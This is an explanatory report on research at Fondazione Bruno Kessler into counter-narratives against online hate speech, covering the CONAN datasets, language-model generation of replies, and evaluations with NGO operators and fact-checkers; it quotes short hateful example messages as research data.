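# Research on hate speech, counter-narratives and cyberbullying at Fondazione Bruno Kessler

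## What is a counter-narrative, and how did CONAN collect thousands of them?

Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) is a research institute in Trento, Italy, where two groups use language technology to study hate speech and cyberbullying. It opened in 2007 as the successor to an institute that Bruno Kessler founded in 1962, and now has 12 research centres and more than 620 staff. Marco Guerini heads the Language and Dialogue Technologies group in FBK's Augmented Intelligence Center. His profile page, FBK's *Marco Guerini*, lists persuasive communication among his subjects. Sara Tonelli has led the Digital Humanities group since 2013. Her staff page, *Sara Tonelli*, lists projects on anti-Muslim hatred, misogyny and bullying among children. Both groups took part in Hatemeter, a European project against anti-Muslim hatred that ran from February 2018 to January 2020. Hatemeter helped fund CONAN, the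 first of the datasets in which Guerini's group paired hateful messages with replies to them.

Hate speech has no single agreed definition. In the FBK interview *Combating hate speech, preserving freedom of expression* (2020), Guerini defined it broadly as expressions that attack or demean people, or incite violence against them, because of a characteristic such as religion, ethnic origin or gender identity. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Guerini supervised, uses a similar definition from the United Nations and leaves the final judgement to the experts who took part in its studies.

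A counter-narrative is a non-aggressive, reasoned reply to a hateful message. Researchers in language technology also call it counterspeech. Bonaldi prefers that word, noting that social scientists use "counter-narrative" for any account that challenges a dominant view.

*CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show what counts as a counter-narrative. Someone writes that they hate Muslims and that Muslims should not exist. The reply "Muslims are human too. People can choose their own religion" is a counter-narrative. A reply that calls the writer a "stupid backwards thinking idiot" is not, although it takes the same side, because it escalates the conversation. The paper also defines a counter-narrative as a response with "fact-bound arguments", yet the approved reply contains no checkable fact, so in practice the demand for evidence is fairly loose compared with the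 strict ban on aggression.

### The case for replying

Social media companies mostly deal with hate speech by deleting posts and suspending accounts. In the 2020 interview, Guerini objected that this exposes them to accusations of censorship and depends on identifying hate speech correctly. Users often report whatever upsets them, and some report posts to silence opponents, so moderators have to check each case. He also pointed to messages that stir up hostility without meeting any formal definition of hate speech, such as the claim that violent crime has risen since a certain group began to arrive. That claim may rest on a true but spurious correlation. Moderators have no clear ground for deleting it, but someone replying to it can explain what is wrong with it.

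Bonaldi also cites research on moderation, which found that users get around word filters by changing the spelling of banned terms, or continue on another platform. Some become more toxic after moderators act against them.

Guerini expected replies to work mainly on bystanders. He argued that readers who see a stream of slurs come to regard slurs as normal, and that a polite reply among them interrupts this. He conceded that the haters might never change their minds. These arguments make a stronger case against deletion than for replies, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether replies change anyone's behaviour. A reply also leaves the hateful message in place for its targets to read. A platform could delete the worst posts and encourage replies to the rest, which is roughly what the argument about borderline messages supports.

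Some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) already train NGO operators, who are staff members or volunteers, to step into hateful conversations and write counter-narratives. But there is too much hate speech for them to answer by hand. Chung and colleagues call manual intervention "a toil of Sisyphus", and they wanted software to share the work. The obvious candidate was a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to an input. Developers can adapt an existing model to one task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. In 2019, there were hardly any suitable examples for counter-narratives.

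### How the operators wrote the replies

CONAN is short for "COunter NArratives through Nichesourcing". Nichesourcing means collecting data from a small group of trained experts instead of an anonymous crowd. CONAN's experts came from three partner NGOs in the Hatemeter project: Stop Hate UK, the Collectif contre l'Islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. The University of Trento coordinated Hatemeter, and FBK led the technical work. According to FBK's project page, *Hatemeter*, the European Union contributed €729,292.30, of which FBK received €188,338.12. Like Hatemeter, CONAN covers only anti-Muslim hatred.

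Each pair consists of one hateful message and one counter-narrative that answers it. Chung and colleagues started with the hateful messages. For each language, they asked two native-speaking NGO trainers to write around 50 short texts covering the usual arguments against Islam. They put these texts into an online form, where an operator could write up to five replies to each. In a second form, operators made up a hateful text of their own and answered it.

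The team then held nine sessions, three per language, on different days. Around 20 operators usually sat together in a room at the NGO, each at a computer, and a trainer briefly explained the task. Each session lasted about three hours, because operators in a pilot were too tired to write effective replies after that. At least 111 people took part, and a reply took about 8 minutes on average. These figures are consistent, since 4,078 replies at 8 minutes each take about 544 hours, and nine three-hour sessions with 20 people total 540 hours.

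The operators followed guidelines that the three NGOs largely shared. Replies should be civil and draw on credible evidence, and writers should think beforehand about the effect a reply may have and be careful with sarcasm, which can antagonise. The researchers added an instruction slightly at odds with these guidelines, asking operators to follow their intuitions and not overthink. They reasoned that a model learns little from a few perfect examples. CONAN therefore contains replies that trained people wrote at a steady working pace, and some are better than others.

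Chung and colleagues had the operators reply in a simulation rather than to real people, for two reasons. If they had published replies from live accounts, hate spreaders could have traced the operators and attacked them online. They also wanted the data to remain available. Anyone can download invented texts in full, but copyright limits usually oblige researchers to share only the identifiers of real tweets, which stop working once the platform deletes the posts. A collection of hateful tweets and replies that Binny Mathew and colleagues gathered in 2018 lost more than 60% of its pairs this way within a short time. Many of its replies also came from ordinary users and contained insults of the kind that NGOs train their operators to avoid.

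### From 4,078 pairs to 15,024

The sessions produced 1,288 English, 1,719 French and 1,071 Italian pairs, 4,078 in all. The researchers then hired three non-expert annotators for roughly 200 hours. The annotators wrote two paraphrases of every hateful text and matched each paraphrase with the replies to the original, which tripled the number of pairs to 12,234. They also translated the original French and Italian pairs into English, which added 2,790 more and brought the total to 15,024. NGO trainers checked the new material in their own language.

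| | English | French | Italian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 1,288 | 1,719 | 1,071 | 4,078 |
| Added by paraphrase | 2,576 | 3,438 | 2,142 | 8,156 |
| Added by translation | 2,790 | – | – | 2,790 |
| All pairs | 6,654 | 5,157 | 3,213 | 15,024 |
| Hateful texts before paraphrase | 136 | 50 | 62 | 248 |
| Average replies per hateful text | 9.5 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 16.4 |

The public version is slightly smaller. Guerini, in *Counter-narratives datasets to fight hate speech*, explains that the team later deleted nine original pairs that fell below its standard, and 36 pairs once their copies are included, which leaves 14,988. (The nine were presumably French or Italian, since only those had a translation as well as two paraphrased copies.)

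Experts wrote about 4,000 of CONAN's counter-narratives. The headline figure is higher because it also includes paraphrased hateful texts, which added no new replies, and translations of existing replies.

### What kinds of reply the operators chose

Two annotators per language labelled each reply by type, using a list from earlier research that included presenting facts, pointing out hypocrisy, denouncing the message and using humour. Chung and colleagues added counter-questions because they noticed that operators often replied with one. For instance, when a text accused Muslims of rape, an Italian operator asked whether the writer meant every adult Muslim man in Italy, and what data supported the claim.

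Facts were the most common type in all three languages, making up 38% of the labels in English, 37% in French and 47% in Italian. Denunciation, hypocrisy and counter-questions came next, in an order that varied by language. Negative tone rounded to zero in all three, so the operators evidently followed the rule on civility.

The annotators found it hard to tell the types apart. Before they met to settle differences, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Replies often mix approaches, and the annotators assigned two labels in more than half of the cases. For the topic of the hateful text, such as terrorism, culture or the oppression of women, kappa was 0.92. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is high partly because they had asked the trainers for short, prototypical arguments, and most of the texts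 make only one. Agreement on posts from real users would probably be lower.

Topics also varied by country more than the paper's phrase "quite evenly" suggests. The supposed Islamisation of society accounted for 36% of topic labels in Italian and 7% in French, while the treatment of women accounted for 25% in French and 4% in each of the other languages. If a system trained on one country's pairs were used in another, the accusations there would be rather different from those in its training data.

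### Three tests of the data

Three annotators then judged samples of the pairs. In the first test, they read 120 pairs and said whether the reply was clearly linked to the hateful text. Twenty pairs were original, 50 had the hateful text paraphrased, and 50 matched a hateful text with a reply to a different one. The annotators saw a clear link 85% of the time for the originals, 74% for the paraphrases and 4% for the random pairs. Chung and colleagues concluded that the paraphrased pairs are almost as good as the originals. The difference from the random pairs is beyond doubt, but 20 originals are too few to measure the gap between 85% and 74% precisely. Some replies are general enough to answer almost any hateful text, and the annotators found no clear link in 15% of their judgements on the experts' own pairs.

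The second test used 100 real hateful tweets. For each one, a program searched the English part of CONAN for an existing reply. It represented every text as a list of word weights using tf-idf, a standard method that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and less weight the more texts contain it. The program then picked the entry whose weights were closest to those of the tweet. When each entry consisted of the hateful text and its reply, the annotators agreed that the result was "very relevant" for 18% of the tweets. The share rose to 27% when entries also included the two paraphrases, which added no replies but gave the program more wordings to match.

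The Hatemeter tool, described in *Hatemeter* (Di Nicola, Andreatta and Martini, 2020), used much the same method. An operator entered an anti-Muslim message and received five suggested replies. The program searched a pool of collected message-reply pairs for the most similar hateful message and ranked the replies paired with it. The operator could edit a suggestion or write a new answer, but had to copy and paste the text to post it, because a direct link to Twitter would have tied the operator's account to the platform.

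In the third test, the annotators read 230 pairs written by four men and four women of similar age, and said whether they would definitely use each reply. They said yes 47% of the time when they shared the writer's gender and 32% when they did not. Chung and colleagues took this as a sign that gender affects how operators write, even under common guidelines, and said a future tool might adapt its suggestions to its user. The difference is statistically significant, but with only eight writers and three annotators, the personal style of one or two writers could account for much of it.

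### What CONAN leaves out

The thousands of replies in CONAN answer only 136 distinct hateful texts in English, 50 in French and 62 in Italian. The replies are spread very unevenly across these texts. The French texts average 34 replies each, with a standard deviation of 54, so a few attracted a great many. The hateful texts are also blunt by design, so a program can learn little from them about the sarcastic or softened language that people use to get past moderators. Di Nicola and colleagues report that participants at a Hatemeter focus group in Middlesbrough, including victims of anti-Muslim hatred, asked whether the software could recognise such language.

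Each pair in CONAN also stops after one reply, and because the hater is imaginary, the dataset doesn't show how a hater or a bystander would have responded. Experts whom the project interviewed in Britain warned that internet users notice scripted answers, take the account for a bot and block it, which ends the exchange. A tool that draws repeatedly on a fixed stock of replies runs that risk. Guerini's group later used language models to help build datasets with more targets and longer dialogues.

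### CONAN in Basque and Spanish

Researchers elsewhere have used CONAN to build datasets in other languages. In their survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) credit CONAN's English translations with making research across languages possible. The fullest extension is CONAN-EUS, from *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the University of the Basque Country produced it with two of CONAN's creators, Yi-Ling Chung and Guerini. They ran all 6,654 English pairs through Google's translation software and had professional translators correct the output, a step known as post-editing. This cost far less than new sessions with experts would have.

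The translators corrected about 16% of the distinct counter-narratives in Spanish and 89% in Basque, which is unrelated to any other known language. In one Basque sentence, the software had translated "free from conflict" with the word for "free of charge".

Training on the corrected translations improved a model's replies. Bengoetxea and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model from Google, once on the raw translations and once on the corrected ones, and compared its replies with human replies to the same texts. The BLEU score, which measures the overlap of word sequences between two texts, rose from 7.94 to 11.23 in Spanish and from 4.58 to 6.49 in Basque. Two linguists also rated 20 replies from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. With the corrected data, the rating for how closely the replies related to the hateful text rose from 2.30 to 3.61 in Spanish and from 2.33 to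 3.13 in Basque.

A cheaper option is to fine-tune the model only on English pairs, without translated training data, and then ask it for replies in the other language. This worked better for Spanish than training on raw translations, with a BLEU score of 10.03, but the score for Basque was only 2.81. The linguists rated the grammar of those Basque replies at 4.43, the highest of any Basque version, but their relevance to the message at only 1.85. In one case, the model answered a hateful message about suicide bombings with a well-formed paragraph on how much British Muslims give to charity.

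## How well do language models write counter-narratives?

Fine-tuning a language model takes thousands of varied examples, and in 2020 no collection of counter-narratives offered both variety and quality. CONAN's expert replies all concerned Islam. Other researchers had gathered replies on more subjects, but some had copied them, including insulting ones, from social media. Others had paid untrained crowd workers, who often wrote little more than a request to stop using a slur. Guerini's group therefore had a language model draft new pairs of hate speech and replies, and trained people to correct the drafts.

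### Multi-Target CONAN

Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, started from 880 pairs, each a hateful message and a reply, that 20 experts from two NGOs wrote in about a month. The hateful messages attacked Muslims, Jews, migrants, women, LGBT+ people, people of colour, disabled people, Romani people and overweight people. The researchers used these pairs to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their version had 355 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model then generated both the messages and the replies for new pairs.

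Three interns trained for two weeks with NGO guidelines, the seed pairs and an NGO operator, then reviewed GPT-2's output. They approved good pairs, edited pairs with small faults and discarded the rest. They also checked facts, because GPT-2 readily generated false claims. In one reply, a reviewer changed the claim that hate crimes had fallen since 2014 to say that they had almost doubled. Once the reviewers had accepted about 500 pairs, the researchers added these to the training data, fine-tuned GPT-2 again from the start and began another round.

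Two measures describe the results of the rounds. HTER (Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate) divides the number of edits a person makes by the number of words in the corrected text. A score of 0.4 means about four edits for every ten words, and researchers treat anything above that as heavy editing. The repetition rate is the share of word sequences in a set of texts that occur more than once, so a lower rate means more varied texts.

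| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Four final variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs accepted | 37% | 36% | 53% | 61% | 58–70% |
| Accepted without edits | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% | 3.3–6.4% |
| HTER of accepted pairs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Repetition rate | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.5–6.0 |

The reviewers' work became easier over the first four rounds, but the pairs became more alike. By round 4, more than half of the pairs were about Muslims. The reviewers reported that the pairs they didn't need to edit were short and rather stereotyped, with replies such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Some of the rise in accepted pairs therefore came from bland replies that needed no correction.

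Fanton and colleagues then tried four ways to restore variety, each producing 500 more pairs. One variant received hateful statements from an existing collection as prompts, and another received a label naming the group to write about. The third was first trained on 128,178 pairs of claims and objections from the debate website Kialo. The last combined all of these, and reviewers accepted 70% of its pairs, the highest share of any round. All four variants lowered the repetition rate, but their pairs needed more editing than those from round 4.

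Training GPT-2 on debates alone was not enough for it to write good counter-narratives. When the researchers trained it only on data from the debate site Kialo, it answered a call to kill all Jews by proposing to convert them to another religion. The reply offers an alternative to killing but accepts the premise that Jews should disappear.

The finished dataset, Multi-Target CONAN, has 5,003 English pairs. Muslims are the target in 1,335 of them, migrants in 957, women in 662, LGBT+ people in 617, Jews in 594, people of colour in 352 and disabled people in 220.

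### From pairs to dialogues

Arguments online rarely stop after one reply. In *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) extended the method to invented conversations between a hater and an NGO operator. Two operators with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 dialogues as examples. The researchers then tested 19 ways to produce more, and trained reviewers corrected the results.

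Seven of the methods joined existing pairs into longer conversations. These needed the least rewriting (HTER 0.18), although reviewers moved 18% of the turns. Six methods paraphrased the replies in existing dialogues (HTER 0.36). The other six used language models to generate whole dialogues, and reviewers deleted 41% of those turns and edited the rest heavily (HTER 0.45). The resulting dataset, DIALOCONAN, contains 3,059 dialogues of four, six or eight turns, with 16,625 turns in total.

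### The 2022 comparison of models

*Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) compared five models fine-tuned on Multi-Target CONAN to see which kind suited the task: GPT-2, DialoGPT, BERT, BART and T5. All are tiny by today's standards, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off it showed between safe and specific replies recurs in later work.

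They also compared decoding methods. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the decoding method uses these probabilities to choose the words of the output. Beam search follows the few most probable continuations and returns the most probable sequence it finds. Top-k sampling draws the next word at random from the k most probable words, here 40. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 92%. A fourth method applied both limits.

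Each combination of model and decoding method produced five replies to each of 500 hateful messages. A program picked the reply closest in wording to the expert-approved one, and two trained annotators rated each model's best replies to 200 messages. An operator would have no approved reply to compare with, so all five models would probably score lower in practice.

| Model | Suitable (1–5) | Specific (1–5) | Annotators would use it | Repetition rate |
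|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.79 | 2.55 | 84% | 20.7 |
| GPT-2 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 80% | 7.7 |
| DialoGPT | 3.39 | 2.76 | 77% | 8.2 |
| BERT | 3.14 | 2.65 | 72% | 24.7 |
| T5 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 64% | 8.5 |

BART ranked first for suitability and grammar, but its replies were very repetitive. GPT-2 gave the most specific and varied replies, and annotators chose it as the best of the five models almost as often as BART (27.0% against 27.2%). The decoding methods showed a similar trade-off. Beam search scored higher than top-k for suitability (3.94 against 3.16), but top-k was more specific (2.72 against 2.50) and had less than half the repetition rate. Tekiroğlu and colleagues preferred GPT-2 and DialoGPT with random sampling. GPT-2 had an advantage because an earlier copy of it had drafted most of the training data, but this doesn't explain why DialoGPT did nearly as well.

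They then removed one target group at a time from the training data and had GPT-2 answer messages about that group. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest series of words that a reply shares with a reference reply in the same order, fell from 0.26 in the main test to between 0.16 and 0.18. Part of this drop occurred because the program now chose the best of five replies instead of the best of twenty.

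The scores were highest for women and Muslims. Tekiroğlu and colleagues attributed this to related groups that remained in the training data: LGBT+ people for women, and Jews, as another religious group, for Muslims. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Jews and LGBT+ people had the lowest scores of the five groups even though the model had trained on pairs about Muslims and women.

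The group also trained a second copy of GPT-2 to correct the first one's replies, using the reviewers' edits as examples. On the 50 replies that the second copy changed most, annotators preferred the corrected version 37% of the time and the original 19%, and otherwise saw no difference.

### Replies that would fit any message

The annotators in the 2022 study noticed that some phrases recurred whichever group the message attacked. The most common in BERT's output was "they are our brothers and sisters". Bonaldi treats this vagueness as one of the main weaknesses of machine-written counter-narratives. Such a reply can score well for suitability because it is polite and opposes the hate, but it doesn't answer the hateful claim.

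In one example from her thesis, a message claims that any migrant can become a citizen after five years, even a criminal without a residence permit, and that this destroys the welfare state. An ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 replied that migrants are "just people trying to make a better life for themselves". The reply does not address citizenship or welfare and would suit almost any message against migrants.

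### Two changes to the model's attention

In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) suspected that the model focused on words such as "migrants" and made little use of the rest of the message. They tried to correct this through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words.

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model builds a new representation $s_i$ of token $i$ by mixing the representations $c_j$ of that token and all earlier ones:

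$$s_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} a_{i,j}\, c_j$$

The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ add up to 1. Their entropy, $H_i = -\sum_j a_{i,j}\log a_{i,j}$, is low when a few tokens have most of the weight and high when the weight is spread evenly. Among replies that annotators had already rated in the 2022 study, those with higher entropy tended to be more specific (a correlation of 0.42). This is consistent with the suspicion that narrow attention causes vagueness, but doesn't prove it.

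Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR), which Attanasio and others had introduced in 2022 for detecting hate speech, subtracts the average entropy from this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{|M||C|}\sum_{l \in M}\sum_{i \in C} H_i^{\,l}$$

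Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $M$ is the set of layers, $C$ is the set of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Spreading attention more evenly now lowers the loss, so training pushes the model to attend to the whole message.

The study's new method, Kullback-Leibler Attention Regularization (KLAR), gives extra weight to chosen words. Annotators went through the most frequent words for each target group and marked those that name the group or belong to a stereotype about it, such as "steal". These form the set $R$, and all other tokens form the set $N$. KLAR sets a target weight for each token:

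$$t_{i,j} = \begin{cases}\lambda/|R| & \text{if } c_j \in R\\ (1-\lambda)/|N| & \text{if } c_j \in N\end{cases}$$

Suppose that "migrants" is the only marked word among six tokens and that $\lambda$ is 0.6. "Migrants" then has a target weight of 0.6, and the other five tokens have 0.08 each. The loss rises with the distance between the actual weights and these targets, which the researchers measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard way to compare two distributions:

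$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(a_i^{\,l}\,\|\,t_i^{\,l}\right)$$

Seven annotators rated the replies for specificity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table shows their average scores. Contrastive search is a decoding method that favours probable words but penalises those too similar to the text so far.

| Training data | Decoding | Ordinary GPT-2 | KLAR | EAR |
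|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Contrastive search | 2.62 | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| All groups | Beam search | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Target group left out | Contrastive search | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Target group left out | Beam search | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps most with unfamiliar groups, and the ratings support this, though the largest gain in specificity was 0.19 points. When the training data covered every group, ordinary GPT-2 was at least as specific as the regularised models. Suitability improved a little in most comparisons, and the repetition rate rose in all of them.

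The citizenship example suggests why the gain is small. With EAR, the model cited the European Convention on Human Rights and respect for family life. That reply is more concrete, but readers still can't tell from it whether the claim about citizenship is true.

### Do safety guardrails weaken the argument?

Later models could write counter-narratives from an instruction, without fine-tuning, but they too tended to denounce a message instead of answering it. In *Is Safer Better?* (2024), Bonaldi, Greta Damo and others examined one possible cause. They suspected that safety guardrails, the measures that keep a model from producing harmful text, also make its arguments timid.

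The researchers took 227 messages based on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and divided each into premises and a conclusion. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small language model, wrote replies with and without guardrails. It used four strategies: answering the message as a whole, its weakest part, its hateful parts, or the stereotype it implies. Seventeen volunteers with graduate-level education gave 285 sets of ratings. The qualities they rated included cogency, meaning how many supporting arguments a reply gives and how sound they are.

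Replies without guardrails scored 3.38 out of 5 for cogency and replies with guardrails 3.04, a statistically significant difference. Both scored 4.59 for suitability, which includes politeness, and there was almost no difference between them on an automatic safety check. In one example, the reply with guardrails called a racist message harmful and urged readers to work towards a fairer society, while the reply without guardrails disputed the claim that Black people are uncivilised.

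Guardrails reduced cogency most when the model answered the message as a whole, from 3.53 to 2.78. Replies to the implied stereotype had the highest average cogency of the four strategies, but not by a statistically significant margin. These results come from one small model and one kind of guardrail, and the raters were not NGO operators. Newer models with different safety training may behave differently.

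### Supplying facts, and more languages

A model can also be vague because it lacks relevant facts. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini addressed this in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (2021). According to Bonaldi, a program extracts key phrases, uses them to find sentences in Wikipedia and news articles, and passes these sentences to the model that writes the reply.

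The accompanying dataset on Guerini's page has 195 pairs of hateful messages and replies, each with the knowledge that the program retrieved. An expert wrote the replies, using as much of this knowledge as possible. One reply answers the claim that Jews control banks and Hollywood by tracing it to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged document about a Jewish conspiracy. This reply is so specific that it would suit few other messages. The dataset is only in English and is far too small to cover the subject.

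The ML-MTCONAN-KN dataset has 2,384 entries, 596 each in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish, according to Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity. Each entry contains a hateful message, a counter-narrative and relevant background knowledge. Human translators produced the Basque, Italian and Spanish versions from English pairs.

Research teams used the dataset in a shared task, a contest in which every team works on the same problem, at the COLING 2025 conference in Abu Dhabi. They had to generate counter-narratives in all four languages from the message and the knowledge. Basque was a demanding test, since Bengoetxea and colleagues had found in 2024 that adding training data from other languages improved results in English and Spanish but made them worse in Basque.

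Bennie and colleagues (2025), in *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, report a top-ranking result in Basque. They used simulated annealing in fine-tuning, a search method that accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre one. They also critically examined the task's evaluation tools, especially JudgeLM, a language model that grades other models' output. A high rank from such a judge doesn't show that Basque readers would find the replies good.

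### Describing the stereotype to the model

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers in France and Spain, uses ML-MTCONAN-KN to return to the problem of vague replies. It shares three co-authors with the guardrail study. Native speakers labelled 496 messages in each of English, Spanish and Italian. They recorded whether each message states a stereotype openly, what kind of trait it assigns to the group (such as criminality or low intelligence), and whether it makes the claim about every member, most members or the group's supposed nature.

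The researchers compared four prompts. The first contained only the hateful message, the second added a short sentence stating the implied stereotype, the third added the detailed labels instead, and the fourth contained all of these. For 25 messages per language, three native speakers rated the replies written by Ministral (another small Mistral model) and voted for the best.

| | Message only | With implied stereotype | With labels | With both |
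|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency, English | 3.24 | 2.79 | 4.36 | 4.57 |
| Cogency, Spanish | 3.23 | 3.27 | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Cogency, Italian | 3.44 | 2.97 | 3.93 | 4.68 |
| Votes for best reply, all languages | 11 | 10 | 71 | 133 |

These differences are much larger than those from attention regularisation, although the studies used different models and raters. The detailed labels produced the improvement, while stating the stereotype in one sentence brought no general benefit and lowered cogency in English and Italian.

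Length may account for some of it. In the Italian example that Damo and colleagues print in English translation, the reply from the fullest prompt is more than twice as long as the reply from the plain one. Longer replies have room for more facts and arguments, both of which the raters scored. The longer reply also denies that women who have abortions are criminals, a claim that wasn't in the hateful message. The word "criminals" probably came from the label for the trait, "Moral and Criminal Threat".

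People assigned these labels by hand, so a practical tool would need software to assign them. That may be hard, because even the trained native speakers often disagreed about whether a message contained a stereotype. Their agreement in English was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

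## Do the machine-written replies help experts and persuade readers?

Guerini's group first tested the Hatemeter search tool with NGO operators. It suggested replies from CONAN and didn't use a language model. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, along with the rest of the Hatemeter platform, which also tracked anti-Muslim hashtags on Twitter. The researchers preferred existing replies because language models at the time often wrote dull or clumsy text that operators might have spent their time correcting.

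112 operators in Britain, France and Italy tried the platform, some with the suggestion tool and some without. With the tool, a reply took between 2 and 5 minutes on average, depending on the country and on whether the operator adapted a suggestion or wrote something new. Without it, a reply took about 8 minutes. The researchers calculated the 8-minute figure from separate sessions by dividing the total time by the number of replies, so it may include pauses that are missing from the tool's logs.

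Operators adapted 999 suggestions and wrote 335 new replies. Chung and colleagues interpret this as an accuracy of around 75%, which is generous, because the operators changed the suggestions heavily (HTER above 0.4). They did some of this rewriting because the researchers had asked them to paraphrase suggestions to keep the replies varied. In Britain, adapting a suggestion took slightly longer than writing a new reply with the suggestions in view. The tool seems to have helped mainly by giving people ideas. Operators rated it 6.85 out of 10, and some thought it would be most useful to inexperienced colleagues.

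### Hate mixed with misinformation

The group's more recent work with experts is part of Hatedemics, a project funded by the European Union's Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme. The organisations that helped include the NGO SOS Malta and the fact-checking organisations Maldita in Spain and Demagog in Poland. The project deals with messages that combine hate with misinformation. NGO operators usually answer these with empathy and challenge the stereotype, while fact-checkers correct the claim in neutral language.

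In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) compared the two approaches and a mixture of them. They wrote hateful messages around claims from real fact-checking articles. One message says that Canada wants to make it illegal to protest against "LGBTQ stuff". According to the fact-checking article, an Ontario bill would let the attorney general temporarily ban intimidation, including homophobic protests, within 100 metres of certain properties. The researchers kept 108 messages for which they also had NGO material about the stereotype.

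GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote three two-sentence replies to each message, 324 in all. For the NGO strategy, the prompt contained NGO guidelines and the NGO material. For the fact-checker strategy, it contained fact-checkers' guidelines and the article. The mixed strategy used both documents and new guidelines that the researchers developed with the experts.

Twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers reviewed the replies, with one expert per reply. They corrected the text, checked it against the documents and marked the passages that supported it.

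| Strategy | Reviewers | Replies | Edited | HTER of edited replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Fact-checkers | 108 | 49 (45.4%) | 0.47 |
| NGO | NGO operators | 108 | 79 (73.1%) | 0.36 |
| Mixed | Fact-checkers | 32 | 14 (43.8%) | 0.29 |
| Mixed | NGO operators | 76 | 52 (68.4%) | 0.35 |
| All | | 324 | 194 (59.9%) | |

The experts edited about 60% of the replies. Their editing rate depended more on their profession than on the prompt. NGO operators edited roughly 70% of the replies under either prompting strategy, and fact-checkers about 45%. A different reviewer might therefore have changed some of the replies these experts left unchanged.

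Many edits removed stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize". Others supplied missing context. In a reply about Barack Obama's views on border security, a fact-checker added that Obama was speaking in 2005, as a senator. The fact-checker also cut a closing sentence about what immigrants contribute to society, because it didn't suit the neutral style of a fact-check.

The review took 44 hours, or about 8 minutes per reply, as long as CONAN's operators took to write a reply from scratch. The tasks differ, since the reviewers in 2026 also had to check sources and mark passages. Still, the study gives no evidence that the model saved the experts any time.

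Six volunteers then compared the original and edited versions of 78 replies, making 99 judgements on each criterion. They preferred the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for precise and complete information, and 63 times for naturalness. All three results are statistically significant. However, Martone and colleagues included only heavily edited replies, and the volunteers still chose the machine's version about a third of the time. Volunteers who judged the same pair agreed on which reply sounded more natural no more often than expected by chance. Readers would probably notice lighter edits even less, but a small edit can matter a lot if it corrects a false number.

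### What bystanders thought of the strategies

To compare the strategies, the researchers recruited 37 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants rated the edited replies from the point of view of a bystander, on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good". Higher scores in the table are better.

| Strategy | Challenges the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy |
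|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The mixed strategy did best on everything except empathy, where the NGO strategy was slightly ahead. This is partly because the NGO prompt didn't include the article that corrected the claim. The more useful finding is that a short reply can correct a claim and show empathy without doing either noticeably worse.

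The result for discouraging agreement is weaker than the paper suggests. It concludes that the mixed strategy did significantly better than the fact-checker strategy, but the significance test it reports compares the mixed strategy with the NGO strategy, which scored lowest.

The raters often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.25). They saw only replies that experts had reviewed, so their ratings don't show how well the model's unedited replies would do. The raters were also told that every message contained misinformation and a stereotype, so they already knew which side was right when they guessed how a reply would affect an undecided reader.

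### CATCH-ME: longer dialogues in five languages

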